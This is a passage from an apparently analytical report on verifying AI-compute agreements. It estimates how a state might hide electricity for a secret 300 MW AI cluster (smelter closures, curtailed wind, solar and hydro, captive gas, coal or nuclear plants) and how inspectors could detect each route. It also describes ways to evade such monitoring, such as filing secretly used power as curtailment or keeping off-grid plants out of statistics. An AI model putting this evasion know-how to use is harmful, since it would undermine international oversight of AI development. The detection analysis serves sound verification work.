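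This method is slow and imprecise. Dunse and colleagues averaged over three years because the number of spikes varies widely from year to year, and they had to give the model the smelters' locations. Their emissions estimate for another smelter, Bell Bay, rose from 4 to 12 tonnes between 2015 and 2016, an increase as large as Point Henry's entire emissions. A second model showed no such rise, but its margin of error for all of Australia was larger than the estimate. An instrument fault also left the station without usable CF₄ data from late 2019 through 2020. Emissions per tonne of metal varied more than threefold between smelters and years, so an inspector could confirm that a smelter had closed but could not work out how much a running one produced.

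In China, one smelter's CF₄ emissions would be too small to detect in the national total. *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China* (An, Prinn and colleagues, 2024) used measurements from nine stations to estimate that the country emitted 8,300 tonnes of CF₄ in 2021, with a range of 7,700 to 8,900. China made about 39 million tonnes of aluminium that year. If all the gas came from smelters, one that made 190,000 tonnes of aluminium a year would emit about 40 tonnes, a fifteenth of the estimate's 600-tonne margin of error. The study could still match emissions to the main aluminium regions, partly because smelters and chip factories release CF₄ and a related gas in different proportions.

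China's own reports covered only 34–41% of the CF₄ emissions that An and colleagues estimated from air measurements. But all nine stations they used belong to China's weather service, so an inspector repeating the work would depend on the host state for data. Earlier studies used a station in South Korea, which is poorly placed to detect emissions from north-western China, the largest source.

How long a false production claim could last therefore depends mostly on the size of the country's aluminium industry. In a country with one coastal smelter, a few months without alumina ships and a series of infrared images showing the smelter cold would justify a visit. Annual trade figures would add evidence against the claim within a year or two. In China, national statistics might never expose the claim, and it could last until someone examined that particular smelter.

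### Smelters that have already given up their power

Governments have ordered large cuts at smelters before. Yunnan, a province in south-west China that depends on hydropower, told its smelters to reduce output several times in 2022 and 2023, when its rivers were low. The cuts of November 2023 idled more than a million tonnes of annual capacity. Smelting a million tonnes a year takes about 1,600 MW, more than five times the 300 MW example. Smelters began restarting the following spring. A partial cut on this scale is clearly feasible, and a state could attribute it to drought. But a real drought would also reduce the province's electricity generation. If smelting fell while generation and exports to other provinces held steady, the inspector would need to find out who was using the power.

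In the United States, companies have openly turned old smelters into computing sites. The cryptocurrency company Riot Platforms runs a campus on former Alcoa land at Rockdale, Texas, with 700 MW of infrastructure according to Data Center Map's *Riot Platforms Rockdale*. Riot has since moved into AI. Connect CRE's *Riot Signs AMD to Enormous Lease Agreement at Former Alcoa Plant Site* describes a deal with the chipmaker AMD worth up to $1 billion. A larger lease followed, for 191 MW of IT power over 20 years, to a tenant that Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease* identifies only as "a leading frontier AI lab". With cooling, that lease alone would need about 230 to 270 MW.

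Alcoa's other Massena plant, Massena East, closed in 2014 with a capacity of 84,000 tonnes a year. Part of it has housed bitcoin mining since 2018. 凤凰网's *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's coverage, says up to 435 MW is now available there, though producing 84,000 tonnes of aluminium a year would need only about 135 MW. An inspector who judged the site's potential from its last output would underestimate it by a factor of three. The bitcoin company NYDIG wants to expand the site to a 635 MW data centre. Marcellus Drilling News' *No Gas, All Hydro, Still Banned* (2026) reported that New York's governor had paused such projects in July. In September, the town board voted 3–2 to clear the way locally, according to New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026). Alcoa announced in October that it would sell part of the site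 for up to $315 million, but did not name the buyer.

The smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, shut in 2022, and its owner, Century Aluminum, sold the site to the data-centre company TeraWulf in early 2026. TeraWulf (2026) told Kentucky's energy regulators that it was building a 482 MW data centre there, with about 370 MW for computing, and would reuse the smelter's transmission lines. Anthropic has a 20-year lease on the data centre and will spend about $10 billion on equipment.

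### When a closure is just a closure

Most smelters close for reasons unrelated to hidden computing, such as the rising energy costs and falling aluminium prices reported in Fastmarkets' *Century's Hawesville smelter to close as energy soars, Aluminium prices slump*. The United States had about 30 smelters in 1980. Fastmarkets' *Century Aluminum to build green aluminium smelter in the US* counted four after another closed in Missouri, a decline of about 4.5% a year. If the 249 smelters in the worldwide inventory closed at the same rate, an inspector would see about eleven closures a year, almost none of them intended to free power for hidden computing.

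Even when a smelter closure frees power for AI, the government may not have planned it. SAFE, an American energy policy group, estimates that a new US smelter would need power at about $40 per megawatt-hour to compete, while a data centre can pay about $115. On 2.63 TWh a year, the difference is almost $200 million. Bloomberg's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026) reported that Alcoa has been trying to sell ten former smelter sites, and Aluminum Market Update puts its target at $500 million to $1 billion over five years. Secrecy is also weak evidence of a government plan, since Alcoa's buyer and Riot's tenant both went unnamed in commercial deals.

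A closure is still useful to an inspector because it narrows the search to a known site and a known amount of power. Eleven sites a year are few enough to check individually. After Hawesville closed, the local utility lost about $40 million in transmission revenue over four years because its lines to the site were mostly idle. Lines still carrying 300 MW to a supposedly closed smelter would be very hard to explain, as would a construction crew. TeraWulf expects to need 800 to 1,000 builders at Hawesville, where more than 600 people had lost their jobs. If the cluster were elsewhere on the grid, the old site would show no sign of it, and the inspector would have to find out which other load had grown.

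### Other heavy industry

A host state without a suitable smelter could close other factories, but it would usually have to close more of them to free the same amount of power. The table uses typical figures for each industry.

| Industry | Electricity per tonne | Annual output equal to the 300 MW example | Load over a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 14 MWh | 190,000 tonnes | Nearly flat |
| Ferrosilicon, an alloy used in steelmaking | 8.5 MWh | 310,000 tonnes | Nearly flat |
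| Chlorine | 2.4 MWh | 1.1 million tonnes | Flat, but adjustable |
| Steel from electric arc furnaces | 0.5 MWh | 5.3 million tonnes | Rises and falls with each batch |
| Cement | 0.1 MWh | 26 million tonnes | Often higher at night, when power is cheap |

Ferrosilicon plants are the closest substitute for an aluminium smelter. Their furnaces run continuously, but each typically draws only tens of megawatts, so the state would have to shut several, perhaps at different plants. Chlorine is dangerous to transport, so much of it goes to chemical works next door, which would have to stop or find another supply if the chlorine plant closed. Chlorine plants also make slightly more than a tonne of caustic soda for every tonne of chlorine, and buyers of caustic soda, including alumina refineries, would notice the shortage.

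Steel plants that run on electricity are harder to monitor by satellite than those that run on coal. In 2020, satellites recorded three of the four blast furnaces at Gary Works in Indiana going idle, according to Climate TRACE, a group that tracks emissions. But blast furnaces run mainly on coal, so closing them would free little electricity. Closing electric arc furnaces would free much more, and the hot-spot method that TransitionZero uses to estimate steel production doesn't work on them. An arc furnace's power use jumps to full load and drops almost to nothing with each batch of steel, often within an hour. A cluster that replaced these furnaces would draw nearly constant power, so the grid operator's meters would record the change even if the monthly total stayed the same.

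Cement is the least practical choice. The state would have to close about 26 plants that each make a million tonnes a year, and their kilns are easy to monitor. The Banque de France already uses infrared images, taken about every four days, to estimate cement plant activity in 38 countries.

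## Using wind, solar and hydropower that would otherwise be wasted

A host state could also keep its factories running and power the cluster with electricity that would otherwise not be generated. Wind farms, solar farms and dams regularly produce less electricity than the available wind, sunlight and water would allow. Generating the rest burns no fuel and takes no electricity from other customers, so the inspector would find no rise in coal use and no fall in aluminium output.

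### Why power goes to waste

Yu, Norman and Huang (2026), of the research group Global Energy Monitor, define curtailment as wind and solar output that the weather would have allowed but that someone reduced or withheld. It happens when the power lines out of a windy region are full, when demand is low, as on a mild, sunny holiday, or when coal plants keep running. Global Energy Monitor (2026) expects Chinese coal generators to sign annual contracts for 60–70% of the electricity they delivered the year before. In winter, many northern coal plants can't easily reduce their output because they also supply heat.

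Analysts disagree about which cause of curtailment matters most. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's CO2 climbs 2% in early 2026*, blames inflexible management of coal plants and grids, while Yu and colleagues put more weight on missing transmission lines. The answer affects how long a host state could rely on the surplus, because new lines take years to build but a government can rewrite contracts much faster. Myllyvirta cites a model of 2023 in which flexible operation nearly eliminated curtailment.

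When a reservoir is full and the river brings more water than the turbines can take, or more than is needed to meet the grid's demand, the dam's operator releases the excess through the spillway and its energy is wasted. This mostly happens in the wet season, which is why cryptocurrency miners used to move to Sichuan, in south-west China, for the summer. Sichuan's surplus is unreliable, however. According to Caixin's *Why Electricity Prices in China's Hydropower Heartland Turned Negative* (2025), the province rationed power in 2021, 2022 and 2024. On 20 September 2025, sellers had to pay buyers to take electricity for the whole day, and the price stayed at the market's lower limit for 14 hours.

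A meter counts only the electricity that passes through it, so operators have to estimate curtailment. For a wind turbine, they take the wind speed, look up how much power that model produces at that speed, and subtract what the turbine actually produced. For a dam, they multiply the amount of spilled water by the height it could have fallen to the turbines.

This leaves a gap in the accounts. Suppose a wind farm could produce 100 MWh in an hour, but the grid takes only 80. The farm reports 80 MWh generated and 20 MWh curtailed. If it secretly produced the other 20 MWh for a cluster next door, it could file the same report. The figures for generation, sales and fuel would still agree, and the one false number would be an estimate that nobody could check against a meter.

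### How much goes unused

The available surplus in China is far larger than one cluster needs. Howe and Varadhan (2026) report for Reuters that, according to the government, grids curtailed 8.6% of solar output and 9.1% of wind output in the first half of 2026. Global Energy Monitor and the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air put the combined rate at 26.1%, or 360 TWh. The official rates would imply about 120 TWh of curtailment from the same total output.

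The two figures measure slightly different things. Myllyvirta and Qin (2026) explain in *What drove China's historic drop in power-sector emissions?* that the official rate counts only losses caused by the power system. It leaves out some losses from market trading, the terms of a plant's grid connection, and other "special" causes.

The table shows how many 300 MW clusters each of these amounts of energy could have supplied over the same period if it had arrived evenly.

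| Place and period | Unused output | Equivalent number of 300 MW clusters |
|---|---|---|
| China, wind and solar, January–June 2026, outside estimate | 360 TWh | 280 |
| China, the same, at official rates | about 120 TWh | 90 |
| India, solar, April–June 2026 | 8.1 TWh | 12 |
| Australia's main grid, wind and solar, January–June 2026 | 2.9 TWh | 2.2 |
| Japan, wind and solar, January–June 2026 | 2.4 TWh | 1.8 |

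China's surplus is concentrated in the north and north-west. Yu and colleagues report that Qinghai, Xinjiang and Gansu curtailed between 10% and 17% of their solar output in 2025. For wind, the rates were 4–9% across those three provinces and Ningxia, Inner Mongolia and Shaanxi. Xinjiang's wind and solar plants generated about 140 TWh that year, according to GMT8 Press' *In the first quarter, the new energy power generation in Xinjiang* (2026). This figure corrects a tenfold error in the translated text. If Xinjiang curtailed 10% overall, it wasted about 15.6 TWh, enough to power six clusters.

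The rates have since risen. Energy Connects' *China's Wasting Too Much Renewable Power as Curtailments Rise* (2026) reports that official solar curtailment reached 9.2% in January and February, up from 6.1% a year earlier. China raised its limit from 5% to 10% in 2024. In March 2026 the energy regulator stopped publishing monthly rates for each province. A government whose curtailment is nearing its own limit has an ordinary reason to publish less, though an inspector might still find the change suspicious.

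Fewer figures are available for spilled hydropower. According to a report by the grid company China Southern Grid, translated by the Stimson Center (2020), Yunnan used 99.3% of its available hydropower in 2019, up from about 93% the year before. The rate across the company's whole area was 99.6%. With output of 379 TWh, this means about 1.5 TWh was spilled, too little to power one cluster. China generated about 1,424 TWh of hydropower in 2024, according to REN21's *Renewables Global Status Report 2025* (2025), so each 1% spilled nationally would be enough to power more than five clusters.

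### Why a large surplus may not run a cluster all year

These multiples overstate what a host state could use, because the surplus is intermittent and the cluster needs a constant 300 MW. For example, a hypothetical region with many solar farms could have a surplus on a sunny spring day when demand is low.

| Hour | Surplus (MW) | Used by the cluster (MW) | Shortfall (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–08:00, each hour | 0 | 0 | 300 |
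| 08:00–09:00 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 09:00–10:00 | 900 | 300 | 0 |
| 10:00–11:00 | 1,800 | 300 | 0 |
| 11:00–12:00 | 2,600 | 300 | 0 |
| 12:00–13:00 | 3,000 | 300 | 0 |
| 13:00–14:00 | 2,900 | 300 | 0 |
| 14:00–15:00 | 2,200 | 300 | 0 |
| 15:00–16:00 | 1,300 | 300 | 0 |
| 16:00–17:00 | 500 | 300 | 0 |
| 17:00–18:00 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 18:00–24:00, each hour | 0 | 0 | 300 |

The region wastes 15,500 MWh that day, more than twice the 7,200 MWh that the cluster needs. But the cluster can use only 2,700 MWh of it directly, or 38% of its needs.

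Suppose the region has 200 such days a year. On another 80 days, strong winds leave a surplus of 1,200 MW for ten hours overnight. On the remaining 85 days, there is no surplus. The year's surplus comes to 4.06 TWh, one and a half times the 2.63 TWh the cluster uses. Without storage, the surplus would cover only 0.78 TWh, or 30% of the cluster's use.

A real project in Gansu has the same problem. Gansu Energy planned 750 MW of wind and 250 MW of solar to supply a data-centre park at Qingyang. It expected the plants to produce about 1.62 TWh a year, almost as much as the park's implied use of 1.68 TWh. But it expected to match only about 55% of the park's demand and sell the remaining output on the market.

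Batteries would help a lot from one day to the next. On the spring day above, a battery able to deliver 4,500 MWh would power the cluster from evening to morning. That is slightly more than the 4,000 MWh of batteries that Chile added in all of 2025, according to Howe and Varadhan. At about 5 MWh per shipping container, the battery would fill about 900 containers, which would be easy to see in a satellite photograph. But a large battery yard isn't unusual in China. Yu and colleagues put the country's storage at 136 GW at the end of 2025, and some of it serves factories that need power around the clock.

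The battery can't cover the 85 days with no surplus, especially if they are consecutive. Covering a month without surplus would take 48 batteries of that size. Otherwise, the cluster would have to stop or draw ordinary power from the grid, which leaves traces in fuel use and generation that the state would have to hide by falsifying its energy balance.

The host could also run the cluster only when there is surplus power. Computer scientists have studied this for openly declared data centres. In the 2010s, Andrew Chien's group at the University of Chicago proposed the Zero-Carbon Cloud, in which containers of servers beside wind farms would run on power the grid couldn't use. Interruptions needn't ruin an AI training run, because the software can save its progress and resume later. The main drawback is that the chips sit idle when there is no surplus. In the invented region, an intermittent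 site would have to draw about 1,150 MW at full power to use 2.63 TWh a year, so it would need almost four times as many chips as the steady cluster, or more than half a million H100s.

The next table compares the choices. The coal figures assume that coal plants supply all the ordinary power, at the 38% efficiency used earlier.

| Arrangement | Energy from surplus | Ordinary grid power | Traces |
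|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW, surplus only | 0.78 TWh | None | Load that follows the sun and wind |
| 300 MW with a grid connection | 0.78 TWh | 1.85 TWh | About 840,000 tonnes of coal |
| 300 MW with a grid connection and a 4,500 MWh battery | 2.02 TWh | 0.61 TWh | Battery yard, about 280,000 tonnes of coal |
| 1,150 MW, surplus only | 2.63 TWh | None | Nearly four times the chips and a larger substation |

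An AI agreement's hardware controls would most likely target a state short of advanced chips, and such a state would have little reason to leave most of its chips idle. It would probably connect the cluster to the grid, and the inspector could then look for the part of the load that the surplus power didn't cover.

### Working out what the weather allowed

An inspector can estimate a region's surplus without relying on its curtailment figures. The inspector would map the turbines and panels, use weather records to calculate how much electricity they could have produced, and subtract the output that the state reported.

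Mapping solar farms is the easiest step. Feng, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *A 10-m national-scale map of ground-mounted photovoltaic power stations in China*, trained a program on sites they had checked on the ground or by eye, then used it to find solar farms in free satellite images from 2020. Each pixel covers 10 metres by 10 metres, so a solar farm big enough for the cluster would be hard to miss. 王 and 戴 (2026) describe a 2 GW project at Zhanhua, on China's east coast, that should generate more than 3 TWh a year when complete. It covers 30 square kilometres, or about 300,000 pixels.

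A more detailed inventory appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. Researchers from Peking University and Alibaba's DAMO Academy used an AI model to search 7.56 terabytes of high-resolution images and located 319,972 solar facilities and 91,609 wind turbines, as of 2022. The wind count looks low, because China had about 365 GW of wind power at the end of that year, which would mean 4 MW per turbine, roughly twice the average size at the time. The map is also going out of date quickly. By Yu and colleagues' figures, more than a quarter of the solar capacity operating at the end of 2025 had come online that year, so an inspector would need new images at least once a year.

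Estimating output is harder. Until a turbine reaches full power, its output rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed, so a 3% error in wind speed becomes an error of about 9% in output. Myllyvirta and Qin reduce this problem by fitting a statistical model to each province's reported output from 2020 to 2023, using hourly wind, sunlight, temperature and humidity at the plants' locations. They then use the model to predict later output from the weather alone. They estimate that wind and solar plants would have generated 13% more in 2025 if the grid had taken all the power they could produce.

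Myllyvirta used a similar model for the first quarter of 2026. China had 23% more wind capacity than a year earlier but generated only about 1% more wind power. Weather explained roughly half of the drop in output per megawatt for wind and a quarter of the drop for solar. He estimated that wind and solar plants could have produced another 170 TWh that quarter if curtailment hadn't risen in the preceding years. That would have been enough to run about 260 clusters of 300 MW each for the quarter.

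The model learns from reported output, so it treats whatever was missing in 2020–2023 as normal. If a cluster was already running on unreported power by then, an inspector could use the model to detect only its later growth.

The other, more serious weakness is that subtracting reported output from possible output gives the wasted energy and the secretly used energy added together. If a cluster in Xinjiang uses 2.63 TWh that the province reports as curtailed, the difference is the same as if that energy had been wasted. Even a perfect weather model would therefore give only an upper limit on a hidden site's use. That limit is almost useless in a province that wastes enough electricity for six clusters, but it still helps where curtailment is low, as in Ningxia, which Myllyvirta and Qin single out for combining plenty of wind and solar with relatively little waste.

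The inspector also cannot assume that unexplained losses point to a secret cluster. The official and outside estimates for early 2026 differ by 240 TWh, enough to run about 180 such clusters with a total of at least 25 million H100s. Nearly all of that gap must have other causes, such as losses that the official definition excludes, turbines under repair, or dust on panels.

To tell wasted power from hidden use, the inspector needs evidence of whether particular plants were turned down. Working solar panels run a few degrees cooler than idle ones in the same sunlight, because some of the energy leaves as electricity. A thermal camera on a drone can detect this difference, but a satellite would struggle to distinguish a partly curtailed farm from a change in wind, which also cools panels. Output records for each plant would be better evidence, and Australia's market operator publishes them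 every five minutes. A 300 MW cluster would have used almost half of the wind and solar power that Australia's main grid curtailed in early 2026.

### Reading a reservoir from space

For hydropower, the inspector needs to know the flow of water and the height it falls. With a 100-metre drop and turbines that are 90% efficient, each cubic metre yields about 0.245 kWh. Generating a constant 300 MW therefore takes 340 cubic metres of water a second.

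Satellites can measure how much water a reservoir gains or loses, using radar to find the height of its surface and photographs to find its area. SWOT, an American and French satellite launched in 2022, revisits most places at least every 21 days. A 10-centimetre error in its height reading for a 200-square-kilometre reservoir would put the volume out by 20 million cubic metres, enough water to generate about 4.9 GWh of electricity. That is about 3% of the 151 GWh the cluster uses in 21 days, so the error would hardly matter.

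But changes in a reservoir's level show only the difference between inflow and outflow. To find the outflow, the inspector also has to estimate the inflow from rain, snowmelt and upstream dams. If a river carries 3,000 cubic metres a second, a 10% error is 300 cubic metres a second, nearly as much as the cluster needs. River gauges downstream would measure the total outflow, but not how much of it went through the turbines rather than over the spillway.

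Photographs of the spillway might show whether a dam is spilling as much water as its operator reports, because spilled water is white and turbulent and open gates are easy to see. If the operator reports heavy spilling for a month but every clear image shows the gates shut, the operator would need to explain the discrepancy. Clouds would hide the dam on many days in the wet season, though radar images can help.

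The next table shows how accurately an inspector would need to estimate output for 2.63 TWh a year to exceed the error in the estimate. It assumes there is no legitimate curtailment or spill to confuse the result.

| Where the inspector looks | Annual output | Largest tolerable error |
|---|---|---|
| All hydropower in China, 2024 | 1,424 TWh | 0.2% |
| Wind and solar in Xinjiang, 2025 | 140 TWh | 1.9% |
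| One dam with a 100-metre drop and 3,000 cubic metres a second | 23 TWh | 11% |
| The Zhanhua solar project, when complete | 3 TWh | 88% |

Myllyvirta and Qin don't give an error margin for their provincial estimates, but a margin below 2% would be surprising for a calculation that starts from modelled wind speeds, so the cluster wouldn't stand out in Xinjiang's total. It would be borderline at a single dam, and obvious at a single solar farm that normally sold all its output. The method works best once other evidence has led the inspector to a particular plant.

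### Declared data centres next door

A site running on surplus power would ideally be close to the wind and solar farms, because full transmission lines are part of the reason for the surplus. A large data centre in a remote desert would attract attention in much of the world, but it would stand out less in western China, where there are already others.

In February 2022 China launched "eastern data, western computing", a national programme to process data from its crowded east in regions with cheap renewable power and cooler weather. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, describes a network of eight regional hubs and ten data-centre clusters. The inland sites include Zhongwei in Ningxia, Qingyang in Gansu, and Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has its AI campus. The hubs had attracted 43.5 billion yuan of direct investment by 2024. Yu and colleagues report that officials are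 now encouraging data centres and other heavy users to move close to the wind and solar bases, partly because the grid can't carry all the power away.

Private power lines are also becoming common. The solar project at Zhanhua supplies an alumina plant directly, and 王 and 戴 describe similar links elsewhere between renewable plants and factories. Chinese policy openly promotes such connections, so a new line from a solar farm to a large building with cooling equipment would not by itself look unusual to an inspector.

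The programme also makes some of the inspector's work easier. It concentrates declared data centres in a few known places, and each hub has its own team overseeing construction, so the host state should be able to produce a complete list. An inspector could compare that list with satellite photographs, and the state would need to explain any large data centre missing from it, even one surrounded by similar buildings. The list wouldn't reveal chips hidden inside a declared data centre. To find those, the inspector would have to compare the site's electricity use with the computing equipment it had declared.

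## Generating power on site, outside the public grid

A host state could avoid the public grid by building the cluster its own power station, known as a captive plant. If the plant has no connection to the public network, the grid company does not meter it and has no record of the load. The state could then leave both the plant and the cluster out of its energy balance, and the published figures would still agree with the grid company's records.

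A power plant built on site, outside the public grid, still needs fuel, machines to burn it, and a way to get rid of the heat. An inspector would be looking for the plant instead of electricity missing from the national statistics.

### How statistics cover private producers

Under international rules, countries should count captive plants. The IEA's *Annual Electricity Questionnaire* covers autogenerators, which it calls autoproducers, and a data centre with its own turbines would be one. If a separate company ran the turbines and sold the power to the data centre, it would count as an ordinary producer, even if the power never entered the public grid. But the IEA depends on what governments send, so a state could leave the plant out. According to the IEA's *Electricity information* (2026), the 2024 figures come mainly from countries' official submissions, with some IEA estimates.

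National surveys can miss on-site generation even when everyone follows the rules. The EIA's annual survey of generators is mandatory for plants of 1 MW or more, but only if they are connected to the grid and can draw power from it or deliver power to it. Its survey of generation and fuel use also covers only grid-connected plants, so a 300 MW plant with no grid connection wouldn't have to answer either. The EIA (2011) also says it learns of operators when they identify themselves or appear in industry publications, and a secret operator would do neither. The agency's 2026 trial survey of data centres does include questions about on-site generation, according to Energy Central's *The US Government Will Ask Data Centers How Much Power They Use*.

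China's monthly output figures leave out producers below a certain size. Bloomberg's *China’s Solar Surge Is Making a Missing Power Data Problem Worse* reported that the March 2024 figure was 46.5 TWh (6.2% of generation) below consumption, enough to run about 200 clusters of 300 MW for the month. The gap is widening as small solar installations grow. A 300 MW coal plant should be large enough to be counted, but if one were left out, an inspector couldn't use a gap this large to show that it was missing.

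### Fuel for 300 MW

Running the 300 MW example for a day takes 7,200 MWh, or 25,920 gigajoules of electricity. The fuel has to contain more energy than that, because every power plant loses some as heat. For a modern gas plant that is 55% efficient, burning gas with 36 megajoules per cubic metre, the sum is

25,920 GJ ÷ 0.55 ÷ 0.036 GJ per m³ = about 1.3 million cubic metres a day.

A plant this efficient is a combined-cycle plant, which uses the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam that drives a second turbine. A simple-cycle plant has only the gas turbine. The table is based on typical efficiencies and on coal with 21 gigajoules per tonne, or 17 in the row for poor coal.

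| Plant | Efficiency | Fuel per day | Heat lost at the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, combined cycle | 55% | 1.3 million m³ | 245 MW |
| Gas engines | 45% | 1.6 million m³ | 370 MW |
| Gas, simple cycle | 36% | 2.0 million m³ | 530 MW |
| Coal | 38% | 3,250 tonnes | 490 MW |
| Coal, older plant and poor coal | 33% | 4,600 tonnes | 610 MW |
| Nuclear reactor | 33% | 20 kg of uranium | 610 MW |

The cluster also turns the 300 MW it uses into heat, so a site with its own plant would give off roughly two to three times as much heat as the same cluster on the public grid.

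An industry figure may support the coal estimate. Wood Mackenzie expected that moving 2 million tonnes a year of aluminium smelting out of the Chinese city of Binzhou could save about 9 million tonnes of coal. At that rate, generating the electricity in the example would take about 850,000 tonnes of coal a year, well below the 1.19 million tonnes calculated earlier. The two estimates agree almost exactly if Wood Mackenzie was counting in standard coal, a Chinese accounting unit with 29.3 gigajoules per tonne.

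Coal deliveries would be hard to miss. The plant would need about 54 railway wagons a day, each carrying 60 tonnes, or one train carrying 10,000 tonnes every three days. If the coal came by road, a lorry carrying 30 tonnes would have to arrive every 13 minutes, day and night. A month's reserve would form a heap of about 100,000 tonnes. A plant beside a coal mine could use a conveyor belt instead, and an inspector would then have to ask where the mine's output was going.

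Gas is easier to deliver without being seen. At 50 times atmospheric pressure, even 2 million cubic metres a day would fit through a buried pipe about 25 centimetres wide. The trench would be visible during construction and for some time afterwards. If the gas came from a large pipeline carrying 30 billion cubic metres a year, the cluster would take about 2% of the flow. The pipeline's operator would probably notice, but an outsider might not. Without a pipeline, the site would need 50 to 75 tanker lorries of liquefied gas a day.

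### Private gas plants in the United States

Many American data centres now openly generate their own power because a grid connection can take years. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) puts planned gas plants dedicated to US data centres at 177 GW, enough for 590 clusters of 300 MW. Other counts range from just over 115 GW, in Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), to 189 GW, in Martos's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (2026) for Global Energy Monitor. BloombergNEF counted 165 GW, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026).

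Most of this planned capacity may never be built. More than half of the data-centre projects in Martos's count have no named maker for their turbines or engines. Newsroom America cites the research firm Cleanview, which found 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction. Three months earlier, Martos counted 16.9 GW under construction. Analysts differ by tens of gigawatts on planned capacity but agree fairly well on what companies are building, which is what mainly matters to an inspector.

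BloombergNEF tracked on-site gas power through permits, news reports and company announcements, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026), but an inspector looking for a secret plant would have none of these. Even in the open American market, the user of a plant can be unclear. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* describes analysts piecing together clues to link a 7.5 GW plant in Texas to Amazon. Developers can also build some of these plants without approval from utilities or grid operators (Fortune, 2026), so the grid company may have no record of them.

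Outside observers can count on-site generators. Elon Musk's company xAI has run dozens of gas turbines at its Memphis data centre since 2024, some of them without permits. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the site, photographed 35 turbines from the air. The city's mayor had said only 15 were running, but a thermal camera showed 33 giving off heat.

A host state would also have to obtain the generating equipment. The three companies that lead the world market for gas turbines all have waiting lists of several years. At the prices Martos uses, a 300 MW gas plant would cost about $410–600 million, not counting the spare units that a site without a grid connection needs. Developers in a hurry are buying engines and small turbines instead. Better Data Center Project estimates that engines and simple-cycle turbines make up about 80% of the on-site capacity planned for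 Anthropic's data centres. This equipment is quicker to install, but for the same output a simple-cycle plant burns about 50% more gas than a combined-cycle plant and loses more than twice as much heat.

### Captive coal at Indonesian nickel plants

Indonesia is a better test of what outsiders can count where public records are poor. Its nickel smelters have built coal plants on remote islands, away from the national grid. *Out of sight, out of control* (Hasan and Hummer, 2026) counts 19.3 GW of captive coal capacity as of July 2025, of which 15.4 GW served the nickel industry. The total is close to a third of the national coal fleet, which Carbon Brief puts at 61 GW. The University of Maryland (2025) found that the smelters disclose little about their energy sources and that layers of ownership often conceal foreign investors.

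Hasan and Hummer compared their count with an official study from November 2025. After adding 60 units below their usual 30 MW threshold, they counted 20,052 MW in operation, against the official 19,932 MW. The match is weaker evidence than it would be if the counts were independent, because the official study took some of its data from Global Energy Monitor. For plants under construction, which the two studies classified differently, the totals were 3.6 GW and 5.5 GW.

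The outside count was also slow. Three units at the Morowali industrial park, two of 350 MW and one of 380 MW, began operating in 2021, 2022 and 2023, but Global Energy Monitor first listed them as operating some time between July 2024 and July 2025. By then the oldest had been running for at least two and a half years. Any one of them could have powered the 300 MW cluster in the example. The trackers weren't checking an AI agreement, and an inspector with a budget for frequent satellite images should do better, but the trackers were slow even though nobody was trying to hide these units.

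### Illegal coal plants in Shandong

Slater's *Coal power and privilege* describes the Weiqiao group, then the world's largest aluminium producer, which had about 14.4 GW of captive coal plants around Binzhou in China's Shandong province. The plants were outside the national grid company's system, so the authorities relied on Weiqiao to report its own energy use. In late 2015 it emerged that the company had illegally misreported both coal and electricity.

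The correction raised reported electricity use in China's whole non-ferrous metals industry by 25% for the year, although industrial production grew by less than 7%. China's aluminium smelters alone used more than 400 TWh in 2015, so the part of the increase that growth doesn't explain was probably over 60 TWh, enough for more than 20 clusters. Slater suggests that new carbon accounting rules exposed the error. From 2015, large companies had to report their emissions, and those reports would have been hard to reconcile with false electricity figures.

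The power stations came to light separately. In December 2017 Yicai Global reported that the environment ministry had found 45 generating sets that Weiqiao had built illegally since 2013, and that the local government had taken no effective action. Central inspectors accused Binzhou and Liaocheng, both in Shandong, of covering up illegal construction, and the province held 163 officials to account for this and other violations, according to Mining Weekly's *China slams province for failing to curb polluting industries*. Shandong had already ordered 5.7 GW of illegal coal units to close. The energy regulator also sent teams to check smelters' captive plants in six provinces, according to SMM's *Chinese Authorities to Examine Captive Power Plants at Aluminum Smelters*.

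Global Energy Monitor's *Weiqiao Zouping-1 power station* gives exact coordinates for one of Weiqiao's plants, which has a capacity of at least 3,960 MW. A foreign inspector could have found the plant on a satellite photograph but could not have told whether its units had permits or whether Weiqiao's electricity figures were true. The people who established those facts had the legal power to enter the site and demand its records. If a state were hiding an AI cluster, its own government would hold that power.

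### Reactors

A nuclear plant would need far less fuel traffic. At 33% efficiency, a reactor supplying 300 MW uses about seven tonnes of uranium a year, which a few lorries could deliver. Scher and Thiergart point to the US Navy, which they say has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They conclude that a state could probably set up hundreds of megawatts of generating capacity in secret, though not easily.

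That range is too high for the electricity these ships make today, because most of the steam from a naval reactor turns the propellers. Navies keep the details secret, but public estimates are about 190 MW of propulsion and 64 MW of electricity for a Nimitz-class aircraft carrier, which has two reactors, and about 30 MW of propulsion and a few megawatts of electricity for a submarine. Five carriers in port could barely supply the 300 MW example, and other navies would notice their absence from the sea. The range makes more sense as an estimate of what the reactors could produce if all their steam drove generators.

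Russia has built something close to this, a floating power station called the *Akademik Lomonosov*. It carries two reactors derived from those in nuclear icebreakers, and each generates 35 MW of electricity. The 300 MW example would need nine such reactors. Construction of the station started in 2007, and it first supplied power in December 2019.

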